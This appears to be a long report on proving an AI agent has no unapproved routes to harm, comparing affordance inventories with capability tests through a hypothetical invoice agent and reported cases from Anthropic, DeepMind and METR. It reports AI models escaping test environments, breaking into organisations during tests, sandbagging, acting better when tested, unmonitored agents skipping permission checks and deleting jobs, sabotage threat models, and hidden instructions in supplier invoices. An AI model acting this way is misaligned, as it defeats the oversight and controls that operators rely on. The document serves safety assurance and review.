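The reviewer should repeat the first check after finishing the others. If an administrator changed a setting while she was working, some of her results describe the old system and some the new one. She can use the fingerprints to identify which checks to rerun.

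## How an inventory differs from capability evidence in kind, cost and shelf life

The company could also have tested the model to try to support its claim. If the model behind the invoice agent proved very bad at fraud and hacking, the company might argue that open routes hardly matter because the agent couldn't exploit them.

This argument fails for harms that require access but very little skill. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which installed faulty software in August 2012. Within 45 minutes the software had sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. An invoice agent that can release money could pay the wrong account by misreading one digit.

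Other harms, such as breaking out of a container, take skill. For those, a company might use capability evidence alongside an inventory, or be tempted to use it instead of one.

### What a failed capability test can mean

Anyone testing for an ability has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with Kevin, who might be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the testers show him only Yuan vases, his results are informative about that ability only to the extent that Yuan and Ming vases are similar.

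A model that passes a well-chosen test has the ability tested, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not give it a fair chance.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how much the budget matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested five models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

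Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, larger budgets and different agent setups, and Astra solved three more problems. The new solutions cost from $363 to $1,384 each, so the original $300 limit would have ruled them out. Astra solved two of the three problems in only one of three attempts. A model that solves a problem a third of the time will still fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time.

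The test was also harder because models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Epoch AI mentions an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could therefore find a proof and still fail because it ran out of money while translating it.

Tools and settings can matter as much as money. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that a model has to work out without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with one setting that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and another that condenses long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's setup.

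The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case judged Gemini's failed tests to be moderate evidence that it couldn't reliably do the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the relevant skills in deployment. They also pointed out that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could.

### Why one open route refutes an inventory

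The claim that the invoice agent has no unapproved route to a payment has the same logical form as the claim that a model cannot do something, because both are claims that something does not exist. One example is enough to refute either claim, but supporting either one takes a complete search.

To show that a model can't break out of a container, a tester would have to consider every prompt, tool, budget and agent setup, including ones nobody has invented yet. An inventory only has to cover the parts that people installed in a deployment, each of which has an owner and a list of settings. The list may be long, and programmers forget things, but a reviewer can work through it.

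The company can also shorten its search by blocking connections by default, but a tester has no similar way to reduce the number of prompts that might reveal a hidden skill.

This advantage disappears if the inventory is incomplete, because a single missed route can make the claim false.

### When a barrier depends on skill

Whether a route exists depends only on the system, but whether a barrier blocks that route also depends on the agent's ability to get past it. In 2026, Anthropic's models got online through an open path, whereas OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment. A single probe can find an open path but can't reveal an unknown flaw, because the barrier works normally until somebody exploits the flaw.

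Each barrier in an inventory therefore needs a note on what it would take to get past it. The notes for the invoice agent might look like this.

| Barrier | What it would take to get past it | Would a more capable model be more likely to succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| The host machine has no wireless hardware | A person who installs some | Hardly |
| The bank rejects release orders from the agent's credential | A different credential, or a flaw in the bank's systems | Yes |
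| The firewall blocks outside addresses | A flaw in the firewall or its rules | Yes |
| The container separates Python programs from the host machine | A flaw in the container software or the operating system | Yes |
| The clerk checks each payment | A false draft that looks right | Yes |
| The prompt forbids internet use | Ignoring the prompt | No, because this takes no skill |

Only the first barrier is close to a plain absence. The next three are software, and any software may have flaws, so a claim based on an inventory of this deployment depends partly on how good the model is at finding those flaws.

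The company deals with this by excluding unreported flaws from its written claim. That exclusion mattered little when models could rarely find such flaws, but it matters more as they improve, even though neither the claim's wording nor the deployment has changed. The problem is harder for barriers around a test environment because, as Anthropic points out, developers test models before release to find out what they can do.

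A second barrier helps most if defeating it takes a different skill. Two firewalls running the same software may share a flaw, but a firewall probably doesn't share one with a bank that demands the clerk's own signature.

Capability evidence itself depends on affordances. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's Standard harness, the program that connects the model to the games. This harness carries forward notes that the model saves. With another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9%. The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning, since Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

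Changes to tools can also lower a model's score. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to modify the tools on 123 servers in ways that imitate real updates. After the changes, GPT-5.4 did 13.7% worse at its tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4% worse.

A capability score is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the tools, memory and budget the model had during the test. Epoch AI provides such a list for its mathematics benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026): a container with no network access, an algebra program, persistent memory, the option to delegate work to other agents, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. If the invoice agent's programmers gave it better memory or helper agents, a test of the same model without them would no longer show what the agent can do.

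### What each kind of evidence costs

Capability tests vary widely in price. Epoch AI's benchmark run with Astra cost roughly $20,000, and all its attempts with Astra together cost more than $220,000. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 run cost $26,000 with the Standard harness and, according to TNW, $18,817 with the harness that gave the better score.

Tests with people take much longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five laboratory tasks in person. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models, and gave everyone four hours of training in using the models beforehand. Repeating such a trial for every new model would be impractical.

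Designing capability tests also costs money. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, invited proposals for harder benchmarks and other work on capability evaluation. It expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years.

Testing a model for dangerous skills also requires containing it. Anthropic runs its cyber tests without some of the safeguards it puts on released models, and acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained. The testers therefore need a checked inventory of the test environment before they measure whether a model can break into computers.

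Most of an inventory's cost is staff time. Suppose the invoice agent's first inventory takes ten working days and a weekly recheck takes half a day. That adds up to 36 days in the first year, or $21,600 at $600 a day, about the cost of one run of Epoch AI's benchmark. These figures are invented, and a company with poor records could easily need several times as long.

Thousands of companies can benefit from what Epoch AI spends on one run, because anyone deciding whether to use Astra can read the results. The invoice agent's inventory covers only one deployment. If the company sets up a second agent, it can reuse its probe scripts and some of its network records, but it has to trace the new agent's credentials from the beginning.

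| Work | One-off cost | Recurring cost | Who must grant access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading configurations | Finding every component and its owner | Comparing fingerprints, then explaining any difference | System administrators, the bank and the model vendor |
| Probing | Writing scripts and setting up a test server | Repeating probes after changes | Whoever runs the machines |
| Reviewing logs | Obtaining independent logs and matching their formats | Comparing them for as long as the agent runs | Whoever keeps each log |
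| Placing a reviewer inside the company | Agreeing terms and learning the systems | The reviewer's time | The company's management |
| Testing capability | Designing the tasks and the agent setup | A new run for each model or major change of setup | Nobody in particular for a released model; its developer for an unreleased one |

Reviewing logs can be fast when software does most of the reading. Anthropic found the first three of its incidents the day after it began its July review, although the review missed the fourth. Most of the effort comes earlier, because a company has to keep logs before it can review them.

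Poor access also makes a review take more work. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, and covered only one round of comments. The reviewers had limited contact with the developer, so they spent part of that time working out risks and system details that the developer might have been able to supply. A reviewer who works inside the company, as one from METR has at Anthropic, can ask the responsible engineer about such details.

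An inventory has a practical advantage for a company that rents its model, because the company can itself grant most of the access the inventory needs. It can inspect its own containers right away. To test the model without the vendor's safety filters, it has to ask the vendor, who may refuse.

### How evidence of inability ages

Evidence that a model can do something stays valid for a long time. If Astra has proved a theorem, a later failure doesn't invalidate the proof. But a finding that models can't do something may be out of date within months.

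ARC Prize's paper on ARC-AGI-3 reported a best score of 0.50% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026. By early September, Astra had reached 62.7% on the Standard harness, which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like figure. A safety argument written in spring that relied on models being unable to find their way around an unfamiliar environment would have needed replacing by autumn.

Results on the Erdős problems also went out of date quickly. All 68 problems were open in August 2026, and by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. Epoch AI counts solutions from anyone, so this doesn't measure one model's progress. Still, Astra's 3% score at the start of September was a poor guide to what AI would leave unsolved by November.

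Results from slow tests can be out of date by the time they are published. The biology trial used models from mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026. They still show what those models did for novices, but a developer deciding whether to release a newer model needs more recent evidence.

A company that keeps using one fixed model avoids part of this problem, because better models elsewhere don't change that model's weights. But the agent can still improve through better prompts, tools or memory. Open Philanthropy asked which of these improvements should lead testers to re-evaluate a released model, and how anyone would notice them.

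Google DeepMind relies on regular testing for models still in development. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next scheduled test will not reach the critical level. The external reviewers object that developers are working hard to improve many of the skills being tested. They want a safety case to include a justification for how long it remains valid and a description of the observed behaviour that would invalidate it.

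### How fast deployments change

An inventory goes out of date when somebody changes the deployment, not simply because time passes. Such a change can happen an hour after the review. For example, the programmer who copied a settings file containing a deployment token into the invoice agent's container probably needed less than a minute.

The best measurements of such changes come from the public registry of MCP servers. Kraishan found that 51.1% of the servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or address. Among those that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so at least half changed on the day they first appeared.

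Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found much less change than Kraishan did. Within 30 days, 11.9% of registry entries changed. About three quarters of the servers never changed during the study, and the 5% that changed most produced 61% of all changes. The results differ partly because Kraishan looked only at servers with several versions, while Bharti included those that had never published an update.

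New servers changed most often. Their rate of change fell by a factor of roughly 3 to 5.5 between the first week and the tenth. A company that has just added a tool should therefore check it more often at first.

These studies cover the information in servers' registry entries, but a server's tools can change when its entry doesn't. Liu, Hu and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. The versions were not all the same age, so these figures can't be converted into a weekly rate.

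Tools may also be gaining more power to cause harm. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites research by Stein on 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that directly change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use over that period.

Configuration files show the same unevenness as the registry. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 files that configure coding agents and found that 58% had only one saved version, though many were only a few months old and had had little time to change. In a sample of 100 changes in *Agent READMEs* (2025), the median gap before a change to an agent's instruction file was 36.7 hours. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) mentions one project that changed its instructions 49 times in 19 days and another that changed them 11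 times in 148 days.

None of these studies counts new tokens, firewall rules or approval settings inside a company, which are the changes most likely to invalidate the invoice agent's claim. The company can get a better estimate from its own change records.

### A simple model of decay

Suppose a deployment has *n* relevant changes a week, and each has a probability *p* of making the claim false. If the changes are independent and nobody rechecks anything, the probability that the claim is still true after *t* weeks is

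(1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ.

With five changes a week and a 2% chance that each one breaks the claim, this gives

- after four weeks, 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%
- after thirteen weeks, 0.98⁶⁵ ≈ 27%.

The probability falls to one half after about seven weeks. The invoice agent's claim runs for three months, or thirteen weeks, so on these assumptions an unchecked claim would more likely than not be false by the end.

Both inputs are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table uses the change rates of the two projects above as the low and high cases.

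| Changes a week | Still true after 4 weeks, if 2% break the claim | After 13 weeks, if 2% do | After 13 weeks, if 0.2% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 5 | 67% | 27% | 88% |
| 18 | 23% | 1% | 63% |

The last column shows what a company could gain by reviewing changes before they take effect. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten harmful changes, the chance that a change breaks the claim falls from 2% to 0.2%. With five changes a week, the claim's chance of lasting thirteen weeks rises from 27% to 88%. The company has to make sure that no change can skip the review, but it doesn't have to slow down its programmers.

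The model is too pessimistic when applied to many deployments at once. Bharti reports that 1.47% of the registry's servers changed on a typical day. Compounding that rate predicts that 35.8% would change within 30 days, but only 11.9% did, because the same servers kept changing.

Something similar happens if deployments differ in how risky their changes are. If half of all companies never make a harmful change, and each change at the other half has a 4% chance of breaking the claim, the average is still 2%. But with five changes a week, about 54% of claims would survive thirteen weeks, twice as many as the simple calculation predicts. A company that doesn't know which half it belongs to still can't tell whether its own claim is likely to survive.

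The model can also be too optimistic because it leaves out changes outside the company, such as a bank starting to accept a credential for more operations. It also holds the strength of each barrier constant, although a newly discovered flaw can open a route without any change to the deployment.

### What should trigger a new check

The invoice agent's claim ends whenever somebody changes the model, tools, permissions, network rules or approval step. With five such changes a week, it would end about once every working day. Repeating the whole inventory each time would be absurd, so the company needs to match each check to the change that triggers it:

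- **A tool's entry, code or address changes.** Fill in its row again, then ask which routes it forms with the other tools.
- **Somebody creates a credential, widens its scope, or lets another service accept it.** Recalculate everything the agent can reach.
- **A network rule changes, or a permitted site adds a way to upload data.** Export the rules and repeat the network probes.
- **Another program or agent gains access to the agent's notes or output.** Repeat the marker test and find out where the new reader can send what it reads.
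- **The approval screen, its default setting or the person in charge of it changes.** Repeat the one-cent payment test.
- **The agent gets a different model, or better memory, tools or reasoning settings.** Reassess every barrier that depends on skill.
- **Somebody publishes a flaw in software that forms a barrier.** Treat the barrier as open until the company has installed a fix.
- **A log contains an action that the inventory doesn't allow for.** Suspend the claim and investigate.

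The trigger for a new model is easy to overlook because, if the company changes nothing else, the fingerprints of the tools and network rules will still match. The firewall's rules and the container's isolation may be as good as before, but the agent may be better at finding flaws in them. The reviewer doesn't need to list the tools again, but she does need to go through the barriers, look at what the new model's developer has reported about its hacking ability, and decide whether any barrier needs a second one behind it.

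Better models elsewhere can matter even if the company keeps its old one. Anyone can send an invoice to the shared mailbox, and a sender with a better model might write more effective hidden instructions or find a flaw that the invoice agent would never have found. The release of a model much better at hacking is therefore a reason to reassess the barriers in any deployment that reads strangers' text.

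### Expiry dates and continuous monitoring

A company can put an expiry date on its claim, watch continuously for changes, or do both. An expiry date takes little effort and is easy to understand, but changes can happen before it passes.

Bharti measured this with his own scanner, which used a language model to judge the descriptions of MCP servers. Each judgement had an expiry date. Of 18,543 judgements in use, 747 applied to a description that the server no longer published. Only 13 of those 747 had expired, so relying on expiry dates alone would have caught fewer than 2% of the outdated judgements.

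Comparing fingerprints would have caught the rest, provided the comparison used current data. In 379 of the 747 cases, the scanner had read an old copy of the registry, so its judgement was already out of date when it was made. The invoice agent's company could make the same mistake by comparing its inventory with a nightly backup of the firewall rules instead of the rules in force.

Watching mainly the components that have changed before can miss most later changes. Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and rechecked the top 5%. This caught only about 20% of the servers already in the registry whose descriptions later changed, partly because few of those servers had changed before. About half of all the servers whose descriptions changed were new arrivals with no history to rank. He recommends rechecking a description whenever its fingerprint changes and periodically sweeping the whole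 registry. Rechecking after fingerprint changes would take about 39 checks a day, and a weekly sweep about 2,700.

The invoice agent is small enough that a program can compare every fingerprint each night and a tester can repeat the probes each week. Fingerprints don't cover the bank's internal rules or tools that run on another firm's servers, so those need the periodic check. If a harmful change is equally likely at any time and only a quarterly review would find it, it will go unnoticed for six and a half weeks on average. A weekly probe reduces that to three and a half days for the routes it covers.

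An expiry date is still useful because it limits how long a change missed by the monitoring can go unnoticed. It also forces someone to recheck the barriers, since no fingerprint changes when models in general get better at defeating them. Three months may be too long between those rechecks, given how much the ARC-AGI-3 scores rose in six months.

Monitoring also has to lead to action. Nobody can stop the invoice agent at night, so if the monitoring program found an unexpected token at 2 a.m. and only sent an email, the agent would keep working until morning. The program should be able to suspend the agent's credentials itself and should run under an account the agent can't reach.

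## Writing the inventory into a risk argument and having it reviewed

The checks produce exported settings, probe results and logs. Whoever decides whether to switch the invoice agent on, perhaps the finance director, won't read all of these records, and the reasoning that connects them to the claim isn't in them. The company has to write that reasoning down so that somebody else can challenge it.

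### The parts of a safety case

A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller claims that together imply it. Each smaller claim comes with evidence and an argument for why that evidence is enough. A good case also lists its defeaters, which are reasons a step could be wrong, and the response to each one.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater shows that a claim is false, as when a code sent from a supposedly offline container arrives at the tester's server. An undercutting defeater shows only that the evidence doesn't support the claim. If the tester's server was down during the probes, the container may still be offline, but the failed probes don't establish that.

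The main claim about the hypothetical invoice agent is that, for the next three months, it has no known route around the payment and data rule. A short safety case could have six steps.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The inventory covers every instance, credential, connection and store inside the boundary | Fingerprints of all running instances; search of the container and host machine | An instance or credential that the inventory omits |
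| 2 | The bank won't release money on the agent's own credential | Bank's export; one-cent payment test | A release order that the bank accepts some other way |
| 3 | The agent can't obtain any other right that would let it release money | The calculation of everything the agent can reach | A reachable token, or a service that accepts more credentials than its owner believes |
| 4 | The clerk approves the exact payment that the bank releases, and nobody can switch approval off | Bank's rejection of edited drafts; approval settings | An override, or a change to the approval service |
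| 5 | Every route for other data is closed or needs a clerk's approval | Firewall export; network probes; marker tests | A reader of the agent's output that nobody listed |
| 6 | The company learns of any relevant change and suspends the claim | Nightly comparison of fingerprints; weekly probes | A change at the bank or the model vendor that no fingerprint covers |

The main claim needs all six steps, so it can't be more certain than the weakest of them. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each step, her confidence in all six together is at least

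1 − 6 × 0.05 = 70%,

however the steps depend on one another. If the possible errors are independent, it is 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%. For a real deployment the 95% would itself be a guess, but the arithmetic explains why a case can have good evidence for every step and still be fairly weak.

### Which step fails when the token turns up

Suppose the company wrote this case before anyone had searched the container. Its evidence for step 3 was the list of credentials it had given the agent, none of which can release money. Then a reviewer finds the deployment token in the copied settings file, and the container can still connect to the deployment system.

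Step 3 is false because the agent could use the token to edit the approval service and release money, so the payment part of the main claim is also false.

Step 2 is still true. The bank's settings are exactly as they should be, and a reader who checked only those would be reassured.

Step 4 loses its support. The bank still rejects edited drafts, but the approval settings now describe a program that the agent could replace.

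The token also casts doubt on step 5. An edited approval service could send data to any address its machine can reach. The tester probed the agent's container and host machine but not the machine that runs the approval service, so nobody will know whether this route is open until someone reads that machine's network rules.

Revoking the token and reinstalling the approved version of the service would repair steps 3 and 4 but not step 1, because the company's search for the inventory missed one credential and may have missed others. The company has to change how it searches and then search again. The revised case should keep the token in its list of defeaters, with a note of what the company did about it, so that the next reviewer knows what kind of mistake these programmers make.

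### What the RobotCorp trial found

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes how a team of four tried to write a safety case for RobotCorp, the fictional robotics firm whose chief executive wanted to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company. The team hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's published safety case as a ready-made component, but found defeaters in it that they couldn't answer.

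In response, the team narrowed the proposal to a coding agent for product development, and widened the system under study to include the whole software development process and the robots' working environment. This let them add controls. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence before deciding on deployment later. They had little evidence that the new controls would work, and didn't assess the remaining risk. Still, the trial is a useful example of a safety case that led to a more cautious decision instead of justifying one already made.

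A narrower scope only helps if it is enforced. "Only the product team will use the agent" is a statement of intention, like a prompt that rules out internet access. RobotCorp would need account settings that stop everyone else from using the agent, and a log for detecting breaches. The invoice agent's case also relies on an exclusion. It leaves out the vendor's page-fetching tool because the tool is off, so the company needs the vendor's current settings as evidence and has to keep checking them.

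Part of the RobotCorp method comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are untrue but close enough for the purpose. For example, the invoice agent's case treats the firewall as free of flaws. That may be true enough for an agent that drafts payments with a clerk watching, but it would not be for an environment where testers ask a model to hack. Whoever writes a case should state each such simplification and explain why it is good enough for the decision at hand.

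The person who signs the decision also keeps a register of things she doesn't fully understand. For each one, she records how well she understands it and whether her decision depends on it. The finance director doesn't need to know how a container separates programs if she relies only on a test result. But she does need to know that the bank can't tell whether a clerk approved a payment, because her decision depends on that.

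The team also compared its case with guidance on dishonest employees from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, and found it had not considered that an AI system might influence employees or obtain access for an outside attacker. The invoice agent could give an attacker access if a supplier hid instructions in an invoice. The team also concluded that someone might attack the evidence itself, which is a good reason to keep the inventory, the fingerprints and the probe results where the agent can't write to them.

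### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Opus 4.6's access

AI developers face a larger version of this task, because they often use new models inside the company before releasing them. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, first issued in February 2026, argues that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 poses a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. In the report, sabotage means that a model with "powerful affordances" inside an organisation uses them, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

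Anthropic used the model widely for research, training other models, security, and the safeguards on its products, both with and without a person operating it. The company expects its models to get many of their most powerful affordances inside Anthropic first. These statements describe kinds of work but don't establish which credentials a given instance held, or whether an instance that wrote training code could also change the training data.

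Access still matters to the argument because Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a single session would already have the means to cause a catastrophe. A harmful plan would therefore have to spread to other sessions. The model could spread it by writing code or sending internal messages, for example, but programs or employees monitor this plain text. Most routes to catastrophe would also take at least a few days to become irreversible. Anthropic concludes that somebody would probably notice in time.

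Anthropic also relies on human involvement in its research. It reports that Claude did not commonly carry out any critical part of that research without frequent human participation and review. It estimates that if the model deliberately did poor work on safety research, a given experiment would be unlikely to take more than four times as long. Anthropic rates human involvement as only a weak protection and expects it to weaken further as the company automates more research.

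Anthropic sorts the danger into eight pathways and lists what protects against each. It lists "limited affordances" for only one, in which a model sabotages decisions within a major government. For the others, the company relies more on evidence that the model isn't inclined to sabotage, and on monitoring and related safeguards. Its argument depends much less on lack of opportunity than the invoice agent's case does, which makes sense because Anthropic gives its model so many opportunities.

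Most of the evidence about access is Anthropic's own description. The company acknowledges that its automatic monitoring didn't cover every internal use and that it hadn't tested the monitoring end to end. Outside readers can check whether the conclusion follows from the description, but not whether the description is accurate.

Such a description can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic says in an engineering post that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but that such access is now routine. It distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from the damage one could do, and acknowledges that the potential damage keeps growing as access expands.

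### The agents nobody was monitoring

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes much of it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including the report's account of an accident with unmonitored agents.

An employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of linked computers that held very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents. Because of old instructions that were still in place, the new agents skipped permission checks and ran without monitoring. Anthropic discovered these agents when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs.

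According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record of what the agent did. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks.

Anthropic was still extending its monitoring when it issued the report. On 31 August, it announced that monitoring now covered most other internal uses of agents built on its frontier models, and that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

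An inventory based on company policy would have missed these agents. To find them, a reviewer would have had to ask which agents the main agent could start and read the instructions and settings it passed to them. The autonomy part of the invoice agent's inventory needs the same question. The company runs at most three copies of the agent at once, but a reviewer can't tell from that limit whether a copy can start a different agent with fewer restrictions.

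The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers for blocking requests for help with biological weapons had been off on its human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says this lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

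This was an undercutting defeater for an argument Anthropic had already published. Mowshowitz notes that the company retroactively changed its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". The missing safeguard had caused no known harm, but the earlier rating had assumed protection that one group of users didn't have.

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating as a precaution. Mowshowitz objects to the argument's premise that Anthropic would notice if its models behaved very badly, because the company learned only by searching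 old records that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. His objection is good because those incidents cast doubt on a premise that several steps of the argument share. Raising the rating was therefore reasonable even though nobody had rewritten the argument.

### What outside reviewers could confirm

Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its sabotage report, either because they would help people misuse its models or because they were commercially sensitive. It offered the full text to its technical employees and some outside reviewers, and asked reviewers whether the removals were appropriate. It had followed a similar procedure for its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, when it gave METR all the removed text.

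METR also reviewed the unredacted report on Opus 4.6 and other material from Anthropic. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it found several of the smaller claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR had seen some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught, which suggested the assessment might have missed more.

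METR adds that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about how the model tends to behave, but much weaker evidence about sabotage inside Anthropic, because outside users don't give the model access to Anthropic's training systems.

A reviewer with access to private material can also disagree with the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that models no more capable than Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR didn't think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's rating would have had more confidence than the evidence justified.

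A reviewer who reads the full text of a report still hasn't seen the system. Until one of the unmonitored agents deleted the jobs, a reviewer could have read every redacted paragraph without learning that those agents existed, because the company didn't know about them. Even an unredacted report is mostly the operator's word, which is the weakest kind of evidence for an inventory.

A reviewer who can test the system can learn more than one who only reads documents about it. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about, some of which it has since fixed. Anthropic considered none of them as severe as the weaknesses it already knew about. This is better evidence that the company is open than that its monitoring works, but no one could have established either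 from documents.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered four companies and drew on both a questionnaire and a reviewer inside Anthropic. A questionnaire lets METR ask every company the same questions about agents' permissions, but the answers depend on what each company knows and chooses to disclose. An inside reviewer can check those answers against the actual settings, but placing one in every company would be difficult, and the reviewer needs enough independence to report what they find.

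The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had much less access. They could examine the reasoning and point out unclear terms, but they couldn't settle what those terms covered. RobotCorp's team also rejected the case for its own purposes, but this isn't fully independent confirmation, because Stephen Barrett led the external review and was also involved in the RobotCorp trial.

Who commissions the review also matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on redacting risk reports, choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

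The company could ask its auditors to review the invoice agent's safety case. The auditors should choose some of the checks themselves and watch a tester carry them out. If the agent team chooses every check, the auditors may see only the parts of the system that the team already understands.

### What the public can see

Most people who depend on an agent will never see an unredacted report about it. The 2025 AI Agent Index gives some idea of what they can learn. Its researchers filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, on topics such as autonomy, tools and safety testing. They used public information and invited developers to correct the entries, but didn't test the agents. Fewer than a quarter of the developers responded, and only a few of those made substantive comments.

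The researchers found no published results of internal safety testing for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Some of those developers may have tested their agents without publishing anything. The developers never checked most of the entries, because few developers responded.

Even a complete entry would describe a product, not the credentials that one company has given it.

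The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals with affordances directly. Model providers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

Under the Code, such a provider gives the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models. The report must describe the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances at a high level. It must also describe how people use the model and how the provider expects them to use it, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. The provider has to explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. An appendix to the Code lists sources of risk that belong in an inventory, such as access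 to tools and the level of human oversight.

The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The Code's examples include material changes in affordances, such as access to additional tools, and in how other systems integrate the model. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before offering the changed model on the market. For its most capable models, it must normally provide an updated report at least every six months.

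These triggers resemble the ones for the invoice agent, but they apply to the vendor's model rather than to one customer's deployment. If the vendor adds a page-fetching tool for all its customers, it may have to update its report. It probably won't know when the office manager at one customer connects the agent to an email account. The Code asks providers to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the company using the agent can't count on seeing what the AI Office sees.

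NIST's draft AI 300-1 would help even less, because it covers documentation for models and datasets but not for whole systems. A company could complete that documentation correctly without mentioning the bank credential, the container's network rules or the clerk. The draft would help identify the model in the inventory, but the company would still have to work out the rest itself.

RobotCorp's team found the same gap from the customer's side. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* concludes that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, which they could use to build their own, but that developers don't currently provide one. The invoice company would most like to know what tools the vendor can attach without notice, how long it keeps data, and how good the model is at getting past software barriers.

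### Reasons for publishing less

An inventory is useful to an attacker because it lists the credentials, the machines that hold them, the permitted connections and the untested barriers. An attacker who obtained the invoice agent's inventory before the company fixed the faults would have learned about the deployment token and the code-hosting site from one document.

Models may read what AI developers publish, which gives developers another reason for secrecy. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The site ai.rud.is calls this "a reasonable call but still a notable extra gap in transparency". An ordinary company might also have to protect other firms' information, such as the bank's rules for accepting payment orders.

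When a report is redacted, outsiders can't tell how much the missing text matters. The August report lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's model weights from theft, but the public version omits caveats about six of them without identifying which six, so readers have to treat all ten as possibly qualified. Redaction can also hide weak reasoning or embarrassing mistakes, so it helps to have someone outside the company read the full text and report on whether the redactions are justified.

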